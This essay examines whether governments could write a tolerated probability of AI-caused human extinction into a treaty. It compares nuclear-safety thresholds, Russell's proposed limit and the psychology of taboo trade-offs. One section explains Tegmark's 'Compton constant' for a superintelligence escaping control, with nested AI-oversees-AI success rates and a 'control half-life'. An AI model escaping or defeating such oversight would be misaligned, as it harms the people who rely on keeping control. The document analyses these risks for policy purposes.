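# Taboo trade-offs and the political cost of openly accepting a numeric chance of human extinction

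## What it means to tolerate a probability of extinction

Taboo trade-offs are exchanges that people find offensive even to discuss, because they set something a community holds sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. Safety regulators come close to this taboo when they license a nuclear power station or certify an aircraft, because they have to decide how much danger to the public is too much. Some regulators publish the answer as a number, called here a tolerated probability, which is the highest likelihood of a harm that an authority declares it will allow. Some researchers now think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, which raises the question of whether governments could publish a tolerated probability for human extinction.

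Suppose ministers are asked to sign an AI treaty with this clause: *The Parties regard a probability of human extinction of one in a million per year as tolerable.* One in a million looks strict as a safety limit, but here it is the chance that everyone dies. The British nuclear industry uses the same number for a lesser harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it treats a one-in-a-million risk of death per plant per year as the point below which risk is "broadly acceptable".

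### Estimating, tolerating and imposing

Arguments about such a clause tend to run together three acts: estimating a risk, tolerating it, and imposing it on other people.

A risk estimate states only how likely a harm is. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked AI models how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The question did not cover whether 10% would be too much. People also publish such estimates. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

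Although the two figures are similar, Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years, while the models' answers also count disempowerment. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide for the general public from Britain's industrial safety regulator, a risk estimate should specify the event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. For extinction, the probability is the least reliable of the three. Gunitsky (2026) points out in *We're all going to die?* that there are no past cases from which to build a distribution, so the published percentages express subjective confidence rather than measured odds.

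A treaty can use an estimate of extinction risk without anyone calling a level of risk tolerable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers asking a council to predict the likelihood of extinction over, say, 25 years, both with a treaty in force and without it. Comparing the two predictions would help decide whether the treaty should end.

In the Executive's usage, people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and keep looking for ways to reduce it. They find a risk acceptable when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. By these definitions, a minister who signs the clause declares that the benefits justify living with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction while keeping it under review, not that the chance is acceptable.

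People can also gradually come to tolerate a risk that nobody has declared tolerable. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, made this complaint in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (roughly, "If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). He said that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power tolerate risks far below 1%, sometimes as low as 0.001%, yet with AI people seem to be getting used to 20%. The comparison is loose because he gives no time period for these percentages and they don't refer to a common event, but his complaint that people are getting used to the risk still stands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism of a developer whose safety policy promises only an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level of risk, arguing that the developer will operate with some tolerance anyway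 and would do better to state it.

In the Executive's example of an imposed risk, a dam endangers the people who live nearby, while people further away share the benefits. Because those at risk have not chosen it, the Executive held that experts alone should not make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable. A risk of extinction falls on everyone, so a treaty among forty governments would also settle the risk for the citizens of every other country.

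When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Franzen reports this alongside Hubinger's estimate, but Coxon was objecting to the companies imposing the risk on other people. His objection would be less serious if the estimate were lower, but it would still apply.

The campaign site *Do not accept* combines all three acts in one line, written in the style of a software licence: "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." The line contains an estimate ("very likely") and a tolerance that the reader never expressed ("you accept"), but the campaign's target is the risk that AI companies are imposing. The line works because few readers remember agreeing to anything. A government that had signed the one-in-a-million clause could be attacked in the same way, and the Executive's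 distinction between "tolerable" and "acceptable" might not help it much.

### Ceilings and red lines

A probabilistic ceiling is a rule that forbids an activity when its estimated risk exceeds a tolerated probability. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, gives the example "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk here covers both extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

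A red line forbids a named act or capability outright, without specifying a probability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, lists several possible red lines, including a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems. A treaty might word that ban as "No Party shall delegate to an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons." The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, has since brought legislators together to discuss categorical bans of this kind.

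To check compliance with the red line, an inspector has to find out whether a state has handed over launch authority. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that checking compliance with the ceiling requires observing the hazard itself, which only an assessor's judgement can supply.

In practice the boundary between them is less clear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identify the right worry but are too vague to enforce consistently, and describes a move towards probabilistic measures. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for certain precautions once a system can do a certain thing. These thresholds involve measurement but no tolerated probability. A red line still leaves some risk, because someone may cross it or extinction may come by a route that the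 treaty's drafters did not think of, and the treaty does not state how large that risk is.

### Annual odds, cumulative odds and expected deaths

A probability of extinction means little without the period it covers. If the chance in any one year is *p*, and stays the same from year to year, then the chance of extinction within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small risks this is close to *n* times *p*. A risk of one in a million a year comes to about one in 10,000 over a century. One in 10,000 a year comes to about 1% over a century and about 9.5% over a thousand years. As the numbers grow, multiplying increasingly overstates the risk. A risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year, as Gan calculates, and to about 70% over ten years, where multiplying would give an impossible 120%.

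By the same formula, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade is at least 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is roughly ten thousand times the limit in the ministers' clause. Anyone who shares his estimate would have to conclude that current AI development breaches the clause as soon as it takes effect.

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction gives 8,200 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives 820,000. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers applies the same multiplication to a reduction in risk. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

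The figure of 8,200 deaths a year is an average that no actual year would match. It is not far above the toll on British roads when the Executive wrote its guide, which was over 5,000 deaths a year, but those deaths happened every year, to particular people. Under the clause, almost every year would pass without any deaths from extinction, but if the bad year came, everyone would die. An average is a good guide when a gamble repeats many times and the good years can make up for the bad ones, but extinction leaves no later years in which to recover. The figure also counts only people now alive. Ethicists disagree about whether to include the people who would otherwise have lived later, and doing so could make the number vastly larger.

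The risk to any one citizen looks tiny. The Executive's table of everyday dangers lists the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home as one in a million, and of dying by lightning as one in ten million. The guide compares odds on this scale to picking one particular grain out of a pound of sugar. A 20-year-old man in Britain at the time had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, and the clause would have raised that chance by roughly a tenth of one percent. A minister could truthfully describe the clause this way, but an opponent could also truthfully say that it means 8,200 expected deaths a year.

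### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

How people react to a risk also depends on what they think they gain by accepting it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) classifies trade-offs by whether they involve sacred values, which a moral community treats as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods. A routine trade-off, such as paying for a house or for having it cleaned, involves nothing sacred. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as selling a vote or a kidney. In a tragic trade-off both things are sacred, as when saving one life means losing another.

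The experiments described a hospital administrator facing either a tragic choice or a taboo one. In the tragic version, he has one liver and two dying boys. In the taboo version, he can spend $1,000,000 on one boy's transplant or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Participants judged him by quite different standards in the two cases.

Why money should be so offensive is the subject of an earlier article. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, propose that people organise their relationships on four models:

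- **Communal Sharing:** members of a group share without keeping accounts, as close families do.
- **Authority Ranking:** people defer to those above them, as in an army.
- **Equality Matching:** people keep turns and favours even, as in a car pool.
- **Market Pricing:** people exchange things at prices and other ratios.

Each model supports different arithmetic. Communal Sharing has only categories, such as member and outsider. Authority Ranking adds an order, Equality Matching adds sums and differences, and only Market Pricing makes ratios meaningful. People take offence when someone applies one model to a thing that belongs under another. For example, asking for the bill is polite in a restaurant but would be insulting at your mother's Thanksgiving dinner. On this account, the offence is worst when someone applies Market Pricing to things that belong under Communal Sharing, which is where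 Americans generally place human bodies and basic needs.

The theory concerns *explicit* comparisons. Fiske and Tetlock agree with economists that people and societies make trade-offs all the time, mostly through habits and routines that keep them from noticing they are making a choice. People object when someone states the choice openly. A government that silently lets AI development continue may be running the same risk as one that signs the clause, but only the second has put the comparison in writing.

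The 1997 article is more useful as a source of predictions than as evidence for them, because it consists largely of hypotheses, with examples from anthropology and some pilot data. Fiske and Tetlock describe their ordering of the four models as a tendency with exceptions. What counts as taboo also varies between societies. In 19th-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to give for a wife, but in many rural areas there the idea of naming a price for a millet field remained ridiculous. A treaty needs signatures from governments whose publics may disagree about which trade-offs are taboo.

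### Why extinction is an awkward case

Human survival is as strong a candidate for a sacred value as any. The other side of the trade is much less clear, and the ministers' clause does not specify it.

People could accept a risk of extinction in exchange for money. Gan cites work by the economist Jones on how much existential risk to accept for the growth that AI would bring. Framed this way, the exchange is plainly a taboo trade-off. Gan's own paper reports the risk of catastrophe and the lost value of AI services separately, and does not convert one into the other.

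A country could accept a chance of extinction in exchange for power. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might set its limit on that chance at whatever level it could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Fiske and Tetlock associate national sovereignty with Authority Ranking, which sits next to Communal Sharing in their ordering, so their theory would predict less outrage over accepting the risk for power than over accepting it for money. That prediction seems shakier for citizens of a third country, who would bear the risk without gaining any power.

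The benefit could also be other lives. Miailhe counts advances in medicine among the benefits worth protecting. Suppose the AI systems the treaty permits led to treatments that saved 50,000 people a year. A minister could then present the clause as 8,200 expected deaths against 50,000 lives saved, and call it a tragic choice responsibly made. An opponent could answer that extinction would kill the patients too, and that the companies selling the treatments would get rich in the meantime. Even the hospital example has some of this ambiguity, because the questionnaire presented better equipment and better doctors as a use of money, but they also save lives.

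The wording of the clause does not settle which reading is right. Fiske and Tetlock expect people who face an unfamiliar choice to argue by analogy with familiar ones, so the public's reaction may depend heavily on whether people think first of a surgeon with one liver or of a company pricing its customers' deaths. Even if people agreed that lives were at stake on both sides, they might still object, because the clause would attach a ratio to human survival, and in Fiske and Tetlock's scheme ratios have no meaning within Communal Sharing. A red line fits that model more easily because it only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Their theory does not specify how much of the offence would come from the number itself and how much from what is gained by accepting the risk.

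## The case for writing a number into a treaty

Supporters of a stated number point out that AI developers already tolerate some risk, whether or not they say how much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses it to acquire a biological weapon. They conceded that any society would struggle to agree on how much risk is too much, but thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide.

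On this view, governments that leave the number out of a treaty let developers choose it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

### What governments could do with a number

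The main practical benefit of a number is that it commits people in advance. A company that has a risk estimate and a product ready to sell has strong incentives to decide that the estimate is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argued that setting a threshold beforehand makes this harder and ties the estimate to a decision, so the company can't simply ignore it.

A number also lets regulators compare hazards. If they measure the danger from cyberattacks and from engineered pandemics in expected deaths, they can hold both to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may be strict for one and lax for the other. Koessler and colleagues admitted that estimates alone would allow this comparison, without a threshold. They also argued that a regulator who fixes the level of risk can let developers find the cheapest way to meet it, instead of prescribing safety measures that may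 soon be out of date.

Outsiders can also see when someone loosens a specific standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final policy without them. The thresholds measured capability, not probability, but the same reasoning applies to a numeric limit on risk. If the draft had promised only to keep risk "acceptable", xAI could have loosened its standard without changing the wording, and outsiders would not have noticed.

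A fixed ceiling would also close a loophole in how companies now compare themselves with each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes their growing use of "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. If every company adds a little danger to the level its rivals have already reached, each can pass its own test while the total keeps rising. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to consider lower safeguards if a rival had already built something dangerous without equivalent protection, and OpenAI's policy had a similar clause.

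A treaty ceiling on total extinction risk would rule this out, but governments would then have to divide the total among AI developers, for example by allowing each of ten developers a tenth of it. American rocket regulators faced a smaller version of this problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, and later replaced the three limits with a single limit of one in 10,000, about the same as their sum.

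### What AI companies state now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capability under the terms of the promise, and they largely did. The non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve safety policies that followed. It scored each from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, including whether the company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

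No company did. Meta, OpenAI and the smaller developer Magic shared the best score, 10%. OpenAI earned its 10% by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's policy names more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. On the wider task of setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. Almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside advice on what their tolerance should be.

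The gap is widest for misalignment, the danger most closely tied to extinction, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's policy covers misalignment, but it describes the relevant thresholds as exploratory and gives them no criteria for acceptable risk.

SaferAI judged only published policies, so a company may have an unpublished number. The assessment also predates the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Many of the scores depend on SaferAI's own idea of good practice, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. But this finding depends on it much less, because a reader can check whether a policy contains a probability.

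California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety policy, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had exceeded an "acceptable" level of risk if the company never specified that level.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists as unsolved the problem of defining acceptable risk for these systems in a way that connects to actual harms. Capability thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on conditions outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it. The paper assigns the problem to developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, but not to governments, which Koessler and colleagues thought had the best claim to decide.

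### Russell's figure

Russell has proposed a number, which he explained to the journalist Damian Whitworth in December 2025 in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

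The reactor figure is the first weak point. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit on reactor core damage of one in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times looser than Russell's figure. Core damage also doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material inside. And limits of this kind normally apply to each reactor, while Russell's limit on extinction has to cover the whole world. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so even his stricter figure would permit a meltdown somewhere about once every 25,000 years.

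Russell has not always used the same reactor figure, either. According to Summify's *An AI Expert Warning*, a summary of a podcast he recorded that month, he put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in a million but still set his limit for extinction at one in 100 million. The summary is automated, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the reactor figure is an illustration, and he did not derive the extinction limit from it.

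He gave Whitworth no reason for making the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If limits should tighten in proportion to deaths, those multipliers are far too small, because a multiplier of 10 implies that a meltdown kills 820 million people, and even a multiplier of 100 implies 82 million. Koessler and colleagues report that official limits for accidents killing 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Extinction would kill about 8.2 million times as many people, and scaling the limits to match gives absurdly small numbers.

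| Starting point | How much stricter for extinction | Limit on extinction per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, one in 10 million (Whitworth) | 10 to 100 times | one in 100 million to one in a billion | 82 to 8 |
| Meltdown, one in a million (Summify) | 100 times | one in 100 million | 82 |
| Core damage, one in 10,000 (Engels and colleagues) | 10 to 100 times | one in 100,000 to one in a million | 82,000 to 8,200 |
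| 1,000 deaths, one in a million to one in 100 billion (Koessler and colleagues) | 8.2 million times | one in 8.2 trillion to one in 820,000 trillion | 0.001 or fewer |

The third row ends at one in a million, the figure in the ministers' clause. A government could therefore defend that clause by applying Russell's method to the American limit, though Russell would presumably reject the result as a hundred times too lax.

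He has a better argument for his figure, based on natural risks rather than reactors. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year. This is a reason to set a limit much looser than one in eight trillion, because tightening it that far would barely reduce the total danger humanity faces. But his limit is higher than the natural risk. According to Summify, he puts the natural risk of extinction at between one in 500 million and one in a billion a year, so a limit of one in 100 million would allow AI to be five to ten times as dangerous as nature. The fact that people already face an asteroid risk nobody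 chose also doesn't justify imposing another risk of the same size on them.

The claim that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous also needs a time period. Whitworth's article gives three company heads' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but no period for any of them: 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Russell's ratio corresponds to an annual risk of one in 1,000, or a little under 10% over a century. If Pichai's 10% referred to the next ten years, the risk would be roughly one million to ten million times Russell's limits.

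His broad conclusion still holds, because an annual risk of one in 1,000 is at least a hundred times too high by every row of the table. The choice of row hardly matters to the argument that current AI development is reckless. But treaty negotiators would have to choose one, and the analogy with nuclear safety does not determine which.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the risk itself. In a 2025 paper, he and three students proposed the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, the physicist who reportedly supported the first nuclear test after estimating a tiny chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

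The paper offers a way to calculate the Compton constant, the chance of losing control, for one safety strategy. In this strategy, people use a trusted AI system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Every step has to work, so the chance of keeping control is the product of the chances of success at each step. With four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the strategy succeeds about 66% of the time, and the Compton constant is 34%. When Engels and colleagues tried the method on four simplified games between AI models, the estimated success rate for a given gap in ability ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across the games. They hoped that more realistic tests would eventually give a usable figure for loss of control.

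They also considered what happens if developers run the same gamble repeatedly. If *p* is the Compton constant and the gamble comes round once every *τ* years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

*τ* × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a 10% risk per gamble and one gamble a year, this "control half-life" is about six and a half years. Allowing only one gamble every two years would double it. A treaty could reduce the danger by limiting how often companies attempt a more powerful system, even if nobody finds a way to make each attempt safer.

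The political part of the proposal comes from an interview with Tegmark in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He said that companies must "calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about a system is not enough. He argued that a consensus figure from several companies would create the "political will" for a global safety regime. This is plausible, because a high estimate from a company hurts its own business and is therefore harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner. A high estimate that rival companies agreed on would be even harder to dismiss.

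An agreement would also suit companies that feel unable to stop alone. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but would only if everyone else did.

Consensus looks a long way off, though. Tegmark's own estimate is 90%. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both among the most eminent researchers in the field, but according to Engels and colleagues, Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome, while LeCun considers the risk negligible. High estimates from company heads have been public for years without producing a treaty. Even an agreed Compton constant would only measure the risk of losing control, which might not end in extinction, and governments would still have to declare how much risk they would tolerate.

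### If nobody can estimate the risk

Koessler and colleagues wrote that the key argument against risk thresholds is that the risks are hard to estimate. They cited the lack of past cases and researchers' poor understanding of why AI systems fail. When Russell was asked in his testimony for a reliable way to put a percentage on the chance of extinction, he also said it was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

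His reply is to make developers responsible for that problem. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines do. In June 2026, according to a summary by the news site AInauten, he called for licences before companies even build the most advanced systems. Under a ceiling of this kind, a regulator would have reason to refuse a licence to a developer who says that nobody can know the risk.

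The regulator would not need a precise estimate either. Annual risks of 1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of 100, but both would violate the ministers' clause and Russell's limit. The regulator would only have to judge whether the developer has shown that the risk is below the ceiling.

Showing that would be very hard. To be 95% confident from experience alone that something happens less than once in 100 million years, an observer needs about 300 million years without it happening. Developers would have to argue from the system's design instead, and Summify reports that Russell wants mathematical proof of safety. But a proof depends on its assumptions. If reviewers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an assumption is wrong, the proof alone cannot establish a risk of one in 100 million.

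For now, a strict ceiling with the burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban with a stated condition for lifting it. Russell would probably not object, since he signed a call in October 2025 to ban the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. He also does not rely on a number alone. In his Senate statement, he proposed starting with red lines, such as forbidding systems to replicate themselves or break into other computers, because "safe" was too ill-defined a requirement. He called these red lines necessary but not sufficient for safety.

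The burden of proof creates a problem because the developer who produces the estimate also profits from a low one. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the answer they wanted and make it look plausible. They suggested that regulators check the estimates or make their own, and that companies use outside assessors. Another idea was to split a risk into stages and ask different people about each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much an AI system helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. Extinction through loss of control would be harder to divide because there is less agreement about its stages.

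Because of these doubts, Koessler and colleagues recommended something more modest than a treaty ceiling in 2024. They thought risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Companies should choose a tolerated probability, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, giving the probability more weight as estimates improve. Governments could write a treaty along the same lines, with inspectors testing for capabilities, but ministers would still have to endorse the tolerated probability.

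## The cases against: political prudence and moral refusal

People who want to keep a tolerated probability of extinction out of a treaty object on either prudential or moral grounds. The prudential objection is that governments may have to live with some chance of extinction, but announcing how much would wreck the agreement. The moral objection is that no government may accept such a chance on other people's behalf, and that citizens who find the number offensive have understood it correctly. Both groups would remove the ministers' clause, but they would disagree about what the treaty should say instead.

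### Choices that societies avoid stating

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to present his first-term law students with an offer, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010). An evil deity will give the country anything it wants, except saving lives, if the deity may pick 1,000 young people at random every year and make them die horribly. Almost all the students refused, and the question itself shocked them. Calabresi then asked how the deity's gift differed from the car, which killed about 55,000 people a year.

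One answer is that nobody ever had to approve the car's total death toll, which came from countless separate decisions about roads, speeds and brakes. The ministers' clause is closer to the deity's offer, because people in authority would be agreeing to a stated danger in return for a benefit. Its 8,200 expected deaths a year are also about eight times the number in the deity's offer, and an opponent would be sure to mention that.

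Calabresi had already written a book with Philip Bobbitt, *Tragic Choices* (1978), about how societies get through such decisions. Their "tragic choices" are broader than the tragic trade-offs in Tetlock's experiments, because a society that lets people die often saves only money. If there are too few kidney dialysis machines, for example, a society has to decide how many more to buy and which patients will use them. In *Calabresi's invite*, Tejani (2024) quotes their view that such a shortage is never simply a fact of nature. It exists because society won't give up enough other things to end it, and doing nothing is also a choice.

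Societies can allocate the machines by price, by the decision of accountable officials, by lottery or by custom. According to the 1978 Kirkus review of *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi found each method untenable and concluded that societies mostly mix them and keep changing the mixture. Each reform addresses a complaint about the last method and eventually provokes a new complaint. Calabresi and Bobbitt were also interested in juries, which apply a community's standards without having to state them.

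The best support for the prudential case is Calabresi's "cost of costing", the idea that putting a price on something can itself do harm, whatever anyone then does with the price. He wrote in 2016 that the pain he suffers when someone puts an exact price on life "is real", and he thought economists should count it. Tejani illustrates the point with charity. Ordering people to give might redistribute money more efficiently, but it would destroy the moral value of giving, and an economist who recommends it should at least argue that this loss is worth bearing. In the same way, a government that believes in weighing costs and benefits could still conclude that the distress and distrust caused by publishing a tolerated probability of extinction outweigh the value of a fixed standard.

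Still, *Tragic Choices* only partly supports silence. Tejani notes that Calabresi and Bobbitt counted honesty among the values a society demands when it allocates scarce things, so evasion sacrifices one of those values. Also, many of the methods they studied are ways of deciding who dies, whereas a treaty on extinction only has to settle how large the danger may be. A lottery can spare officials from choosing between patients, but it can't help them set that limit.

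### Agreeing on a rule without its reasons

A treaty also has to win over governments that disagree about what matters. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, described how law often copes with such disagreement through what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle on a rule or result, give a modest explanation for it, and leave the deeper reasons open. For example, people who want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature can support the same law as people who hope an obscure species will yield a medicine.

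Governments could agree on an AI treaty without agreeing on the reasons for it. One might support a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons because it fears extinction, and another because it wants its generals to stay in command. A clause that calls a one-in-a-million chance of extinction tolerable would force them to debate their reasons, because each government would ask what makes the chance worth taking. A government that thinks human life belongs to God and one that thinks economic growth justifies some danger could both sign the ban, but they would struggle to agree on the clause.

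Sunstein thought such agreements also make defeat easier to bear. When judges give narrow reasons, the losing side can keep its principles and hope to win another time: "They lose a decision, but not the world." A government that reluctantly signs a ban can likewise keep its principles, but if it signs the clause, it also has to endorse a principle that its citizens may find repugnant.

However, some of Sunstein's own examples of agreement without theory contain numbers. People with no theory of punishment can agree on a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed about how much punishment each crime deserved and had no evidence on how small differences in sentences affect crime, so they based their guidelines for prison terms mainly on average past sentences. Treaty negotiators could similarly take the natural risk of extinction as their ceiling,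 as Russell's comparison with asteroids suggests, without agreeing on why that risk should be the standard.

But a speed limit only governs conduct. Drivers can see how fast they may go, but not how many deaths the legislature expects at that speed. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI system would work the same way. Sunstein's argument counts against publishing the tolerated probability behind a limit, but hardly at all against numerical limits on what developers do.

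Negotiators can also reach agreement by choosing vague words. Sunstein observed that American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only by settling for phrases such as "a margin of safety". Diplomats do this deliberately and call it constructive ambiguity. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without specifying whether it meant all of them. In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. They didn't write a temperature limit into a treaty until the Paris Agreement of 2015.

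Governments adopted both texts because the wording was vague, but they have argued about the meaning of the 1967 resolution ever since, and they took 23 years to agree on a number for the climate convention, while emissions kept rising. Negotiators of an AI treaty may not have that long. Sunstein also pointed out that people who were not parties to an agreement end up deciding what its vague words mean. If a treaty forbids only "unacceptable" risks of extinction, AI developers could be the ones who decide which risks are acceptable.

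Sunstein's argument was mainly about judges, who have many cases to decide, little time and no democratic mandate for grand theories. He thought elected politicians were free to invoke such theories, as they did in the American Civil War and the New Deal. A judge's reasons for avoiding them therefore don't apply to ministers who negotiate over human survival.

### What rivals do with an admission

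A government that persuaded other delegations to accept its number would still have to defend it at home. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that research on sacred values has mostly looked at low-stakes cases, and that people have to compromise as the stakes rise because they can't spend without limit on every sacred cause. A value is pseudo-sacred if people profess it as absolute but compromise on it in practice. Their choices imply a "shadow price", whether or not anyone states it. For example, a government that declines to put crash barriers on every road has set some limit on what it will pay to save a driver.

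Tetlock and colleagues expect shadow prices to lead to political "blame-games". Fiske and Tetlock had earlier explained that an opposition party doesn't have to allocate anything itself, so it can present every trade-off the government admits to as proof of callousness. Explaining the trade-offs may not help the government. In *Tetlock and Taboo*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan reports Tetlock's finding that politicians who acknowledged the complexity of the abortion debate lost trust on their own side and gained little on the other.

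Leaders who expect this treatment talk vaguely about shared values, delay the decision or pass it to someone else. Rival parties sometimes cooperate in avoiding such decisions. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that parties may tacitly agree to leave trade-offs to regulators and courts, where few voters are watching, because each expects to govern and eventually face the same trade-offs. For example, the US Congress created a commission to choose which military bases to close, because elected representatives find it hard to impose large losses on particular places.

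A treaty on extinction would strain such a truce, which holds only while the parties expect to take turns in office. Forty signatories would probably include some country where a party with no hope of governing could campaign against the clause. The prudential case is most persuasive here because it requires outrage only from a minority that could swing a close ratification vote in one essential country.

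Yet supporters of a number can also take some hope from the idea of pseudo-sacred values. If people would accept a small chance of extinction once AI offered them enough, publishing a number would only state openly a compromise they had already made. But Tetlock and colleagues think the attraction of moral absolutes is strong, and perhaps essential to social cohesion, so people may resent seeing the compromise written down even if they accept it.

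Norway's health service offers some evidence that explicit trade-offs can win support. It sets priorities by stated criteria, and everyone interviewed for *Rationing cancer treatment* endorsed doing so. One oncologist thought it would be selfish to insist on a treatment that cost two million kroner for each year of life gained. But the interviewees lacked trust in the central process that made the decisions. Most voters would also be less well placed to accept a trade-off on AI than the oncologist, who works inside the health service and sees where else the money could go.

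### The publicity objection

Even if silence works, it may not be legitimate. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. If I have to hide my plan because everyone would resist it, that is a sign that the plan wrongs them. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required that all citizens be able to know and accept the principles of justice as the public basis of their society. Bernard Williams called the opposite attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, an elite works out what is best for everyone and lets the people it governs believe something simpler.

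Ministers would deserve this label if they privately agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction was worth taking and told voters only that safety came first. Citizens would bear the risk without being able to vote on it.

Williams's target was the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should keep this opinion itself comparatively secret. Philosophers call such views esoteric. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi defines an esoteric theory as one whose truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

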